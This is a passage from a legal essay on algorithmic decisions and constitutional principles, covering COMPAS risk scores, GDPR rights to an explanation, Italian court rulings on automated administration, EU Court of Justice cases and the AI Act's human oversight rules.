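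The proofs weaken Simoncini's explanation of the gap. He presents the audit as an example of "garbage in, garbage out", in which an algorithm discriminates because its data were already discriminatory. Unequal false positive rates alone do not show this, because they would appear even with flawless records if the base rates differed. He also writes that COMPAS systematically overestimates the risk of Black defendants. If it did, among defendants with higher scores, a smaller share of Black defendants than of white defendants should have reoffended, but ProPublica found a slightly larger share.

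He may still be right about the data. Researchers can observe arrests but not offences, so the audit could not test whether police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police do catch Black reoffenders more often, the base rates of 51% and 39% exaggerate the real difference, as in the invented city where police made more arrests in the north. ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's defence would then both depend on a distorted count of reoffenders.

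*Predictably unequal* notes that leaving race out of the model did not prevent these disparities, because other inputs were correlated with race. A November 2025 review, *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, still mistakenly lists race among the inputs.

### COMPAS against simpler methods

A court might have some reason to tolerate secrecy if it made much better predictions possible. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted better than ordinary people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. Each of 400 people recruited online read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, covering sex, age, the current charge and earlier offences. They guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and learned at once whether they were right. Their guesses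 were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. Their own formula, which used the five facts in the descriptions, reached 68%. They then argued that the experiment had made prediction easier for people than it is for judges, who seldom learn quickly whether a prediction came true and must sort through far more information. When they asked about violent reoffending and gave no feedback, people were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. Predicting that no defendant would be arrested for violence would have been just as accurate as COMPAS, since only 11% were.

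A fairer test is whether people can rank defendants by risk. Lay people read detailed descriptions of defendants from one set of records in another state, and the half they thought riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. Random selection would capture about 50%. An established risk tool (not COMPAS) captured 74%, and the researchers' own formula captured 80%. The participants were not judges, so the comparison with a courtroom is indirect. Still, the results support using statistics over untrained intuition, and they give little reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one.

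In the 2016 Wisconsin case, Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

### A trade secret, not a neural network

COMPAS fits the joint essay's argument less well than its fame suggests, because Simoncini and Suweis are concerned with software whose learned criteria even its programmers may not understand. Northpointe's 2015 guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a sum of a few items, such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence, each weighted by how strongly it was related to reoffending in the company's data. So COMPAS did learn from data, but the result was a formula people can read, like the one-line formula for supervising defendants. Northpointe knew the weights and chose not to publish them. It gave ProPublica the basics of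 the formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

A court order could have ended that kind of opacity, as one did for the Italian teachers. *Loomis* is good evidence of how secrecy affects a defendant and the judges who hear his appeal, and the audit is good evidence that a score can burden one group more than another. Neither tests the harder claim about criteria that nobody can understand. Testing that claim would require a case in which the developer disclosed everything and the experts on both sides still could not explain the defendant's high score.

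Disclosing the COMPAS formula would have shifted the argument to its merits. Loomis could have learned whether, and by how much, the questions about his parents and friends affected his score. If they did, the court would have had to decide whether a father's time in jail is a proper reason to keep his son in prison.

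## The proposed principles and how courts and legislators have treated them

The abstract of the joint essay says that the essay proposes principles for a new constitutional law, but does not list them. In the companion article, Simoncini sets out three: knowability, non-exclusivity and algorithmic non-discrimination. He refers readers to the joint essay for the last of these, and at least one later Italian writer cites the essay for the term "knowability", so Suweis probably endorsed at least those two. Simoncini finds all three in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which took effect in May 2018, but he thinks the regulation protects them poorly.

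### Three principles and their gaps

Knowability means that people can find out that an algorithm is deciding about them and can understand its logic. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require whoever processes the data to disclose automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Simoncini doubts that learning systems have a logic to disclose, and he also points to a gap between the articles and recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. The recital mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, which is more than information about how the system works in general. But recitals are not binding by themselves, and the articles do not mention this right. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contained no such right.

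Non-exclusivity comes from Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and authorisation by law. Simoncini wonders when the rule would ever apply. He calls consent a fiction, since anyone who refuses it has to give up Google, Facebook and much else. Where an exception applies, people can usually still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, but they can hardly do the last if they do not understand it.

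He describes the right to know as absolute, but the text is narrower. The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to the decisions covered by Article 22, so a company that can point to an employee who took the final decision may avoid both principles.

The principle of non-discrimination covers an algorithm that people can understand and that only advises, but still treats a group unlawfully. Recital 71 recommends sound statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data and measures against discriminatory effects. No article repeats this, and Simoncini calls non-discrimination the missing principle. That is a little too strong, because Article 22 itself restricts automated decisions based on race, health and other sensitive data, and Italy's Constitution forbids discrimination whatever tool an official uses. But the articles do not clearly require the people who build a system to look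 for discrimination. Simoncini proposes correcting the input data, though the COMPAS dispute suggests this may not be enough.

### How advice takes over a decision

In Simoncini's reading, the *Loomis* ruling lets judges use a score they cannot inspect because it is only one ground among several, so the human judge makes up for the secrecy. He argues that this safeguard weakens over time. Once an automatic system enters a human decision process, it tends to end up determining the decision because it is convenient, whether or not it is accurate.

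A judge who departs from the score must weigh the case, justify the result and take the blame if the defendant reoffends. Following the score saves the judge that effort and lets them present the outcome as scientific. Simoncini compares the score to a default option, which people tend to accept because choosing anything else takes effort. The defendant can hardly prove that the score swayed the judge, who can always claim to have considered it and independently agreed. He therefore proposes a stricter test, under which a decision would count as human only if the person taking it can give their own reasons for following the machine, or can at least explain its logic.

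He offers no measurements, and evidence from elsewhere is divided. In 2023 a team led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch asked 27 colleagues to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced got about 82% right when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. The suggestions strongly influenced them, but the experiment could not show whether that influence grows over the years. Megan Stevenson, an American law professor, studied Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. She reported in 2018 that judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back to their old habits, the opposite of capture. Perhaps disagreeing with the score was easy for those judges. If so, a legislature could resist capture by making it easy to depart from a score.

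### The Italian teachers

The Italian courts dealt with these questions in the dispute over the education ministry's software. According to Sola (2020), in *La giurisprudenza e la sfida dell’utilizzo di algoritmi nel procedimento amministrativo*, the ministry transferred teachers without regard to the preferences they had expressed, evidently because of a programming error.

When the Lazio administrative court ordered disclosure in 2017, it added that the ministry could use an algorithm only because the law left it no discretion. In 2018 the same section was much stricter. It held that no degree of complexity justifies handing a procedure to an impersonal mechanism, that even perfect software cannot replace an official's inquiry and judgment, and that software must remain subordinate ("servente") to the official. Simoncini admits that this comes close to a total ban but reads it as a version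 of non-exclusivity.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was far more welcoming. Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, traces its change of approach through two rulings. In ruling no. 2270 of 8 April 2019, the judges encouraged automation for large batches of standardised applications where the facts are certain and officials have no discretion, reasoning that it is faster and rules out carelessness or bad faith by officials. In return, they required the administration to make every aspect of the algorithm knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what it prioritises and which data it uses. If nobody can understand how the software reached its results, that alone is enough to invalidate the procedure. The Lazio court nevertheless repeated its hard line in September.

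In judgment no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, the Council of State saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. It also rejected the software makers' claim of confidentiality, because companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with it. It set three conditions for using algorithms: knowability, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination.

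These are Simoncini's three principles, and three passages that Carloni quotes from the ruling match his companion article word for word. One requires a human contribution able to "controllare, validare ovvero smentire" (check, validate or refute) the automatic decision. Another repeats Simoncini's wrong article number for the EU Charter's duty to give reasons. The judges are unlikely to have written the same sentence with the same error independently, so they almost certainly took the wording from his article, directly or through a text that had copied it. There is no comparable evidence that they had read the joint essay.

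Italy's 2023 public contracts code has since adopted the same three principles in Article 30, which requires a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated decision.

This is an unusual success for a law review article, but Carloni notes that the Council's version of non-exclusivity is looser than Article 22, since it lets an official simply validate a result the machine has already produced. If Simoncini is right about capture, this kind of human involvement is the most likely to become a formality.

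The ministry's program also applied written rules, so the courts did not test the principles on criteria learned from data. In 2021, the Council of State distinguished machine learning from traditional algorithms in a ruling on the purchase of pacemakers that Benelli (2025) quotes, but the judges did not have to decide how an official should explain learned criteria. Allegri (2025) still finds uncertainties in the Council's case law on algorithms.

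### Two rulings from Luxembourg

The EU Court of Justice has fixed part of what Simoncini criticised in the GDPR. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

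The judges saw that she had no one to ask, because the bank had made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed to have decided nothing. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

*SCHUFA* addresses the weakness Simoncini found in non-exclusivity, because a human's final approval is no longer enough to show that a decision wasn't solely automated. It also extends the duty to explain to agencies that only supply scores. But someone still has to show how heavily the recipient relied on the score, and a European judge could play down its influence, as the trial judge in *Loomis* did. Criminal courts fall under a separate 2016 EU directive with its own rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, so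 *SCHUFA* would apply to sentencing only by analogy.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, deals with knowability. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check went against her. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies that right. Telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

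The ruling gives binding force to much of what recital 71 only recommends, and it prevents companies from refusing to explain a decision by invoking secrecy, as Northpointe did. Companies can comply despite Simoncini's doubt about neural networks, because engineers can change one input, run the system again and report what happens, even if nobody can follow the calculation. But that result is not a reason for the decision. Neither ruling deals with discrimination.

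### The AI Act and Italy's own law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the same problems through product safety. It places the strictest demands on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help judges research facts and apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This tendency is close to Simoncini's capture, though awareness is a mild remedy for a habit he attributes to workload and fear of blame. In Pellizzone's view, Article 14 rests on a political and ethical choice in favour of human control, regardless of how well the oversight works.

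Under Article 86, people have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the system to have decided alone, so it covers a judge who consults a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and credit scoring. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Commission proposed to postpone, but that chapter contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so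 lawyers may well dispute what effect Article 86 can have in the meantime.

Simoncini (2025), in *AI Act e digital constitutionalism*, counts the Act as part of Europe's constitutional order but stresses that it regulates a market and starts from risks rather than rights. In his view, Article 14 is a weaker version of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Act's transparency duties fall short of the general right to an explanation he wants. He is most enthusiastic about Article 10, on the quality of training data, which he calls potentially revolutionary. Article 10 does supply much of the missing duty to look for discrimination, but he describes it as allowing only data free of bias, whereas the text requires data that are sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

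His main complaint is that the Act is too complex. It runs to 144 pages, overlaps with half a dozen other EU laws and leaves hard choices to technical standards because the politicians could not agree. Allegri likewise finds the EU's transparency rules inconsistent from one regulation to the next. Simoncini wanted simplification to strengthen rights, and warned against using it to deregulate. Simplification has postponed Article 14, so defendants and borrowers will wait longer for its protections.

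Italy has gone further on judges. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Article 14 allows public offices to use AI only as support, makes a human solely responsible for the outcome, and guarantees the "conoscibilità" (knowability) of how the system works. These rules establish who must decide, but they do not stop a busy judge from adopting whatever the software suggests, which was Simoncini's worry about non-exclusivity from the start.

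### Precaution and its critics

Rights to an explanation take effect after a system is in use. Simoncini thinks that this is often too late, and he borrows the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. His "constitutional precaution" drops the condition that measures be cost-effective. It calls for rules above the national level, and above ordinary legislation, to prevent violations of fundamental freedoms that would be hard to remedy once a technology has spread.

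He acknowledges in a footnote that strong precaution has critics, and names the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. For example, both approving a new drug and keeping it off the market may cause deaths. People think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein accepts the weaker claim that uncertainty alone does not excuse inaction.

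The objection carries some weight here. A court that refuses all risk scores as a precaution must predict risk without them, and the lay people whom Lin and colleagues tested were much worse than statistical tools at ranking defendants by risk. A defendant never gets back a year in prison, as Simoncini could reply, but that is true whether the judge relied on a score or a hunch. Precaution is a better reason to test scores before courts adopt them than to keep them out of court.

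### Constitutional values in the design

To make protection early enough, Simoncini proposes a hybrid constitutional law that would work through technology as well as legal texts. The name comes from engines that run on both petrol and electricity. His precedent is data protection, which began with remedies after the event and moved towards protection "by design" and "by default". He would add protection "by education", teaching engineering students why constitutions protect freedom and equality. One of his models is a 2017 statement on algorithms from the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The statement only encourages institutions to provide explanations.

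In 2026 Simoncini widened the argument by distinguishing three kinds of technology through which cybernetic power works. Decision-making technology includes the risk score and the teachers' software. Persuasive technology, such as search engines, social media feeds and chatbots, influences people's decisions through the information they receive beforehand. Cognitive technology, such as implants, connects to the brain, though he also includes smartphones because people already do part of their thinking with them.

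His evidence on persuasion is an experiment in which 900 people debated a human or the language model GPT-4. He reports that the model became 65% more persuasive than a human once it had basic facts about its opponent. The published result is more modest. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons where one of the two did better. That is still a real advantage, and it came from facts as simple as a person's age, gender, education and job.

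Simoncini wants to act on design because a right to an explanation and a requirement that a human be in charge both presuppose a decision that somebody can identify and contest. A person whose news feed has gradually changed their mind has no such decision to challenge. In the abstract of his Italian article of the same year, Simoncini accordingly reinterprets precaution as a duty to protect rights at the design stage.

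This gives designers a great deal of power. In 2008 the American law professor Danielle Citron described how programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, in effect changing the law without anyone voting on it. A lawyer could identify those mistakes by comparing the code with the statute. With COMPAS, no statute specified which of the two standards of fairness the designers should prefer. An engineer thoroughly educated in constitutional law would understand the dilemma better but would have no more authority to resolve it.

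Simoncini replies that lawyers must also learn about technology, and that education supplements other legal protection without replacing it. He does not explain who should decide when two constitutional values conflict in the design of a system. A parliament could set the standard and leave engineers to implement it, just as it could set by law how much weight a risk formula gives to age.
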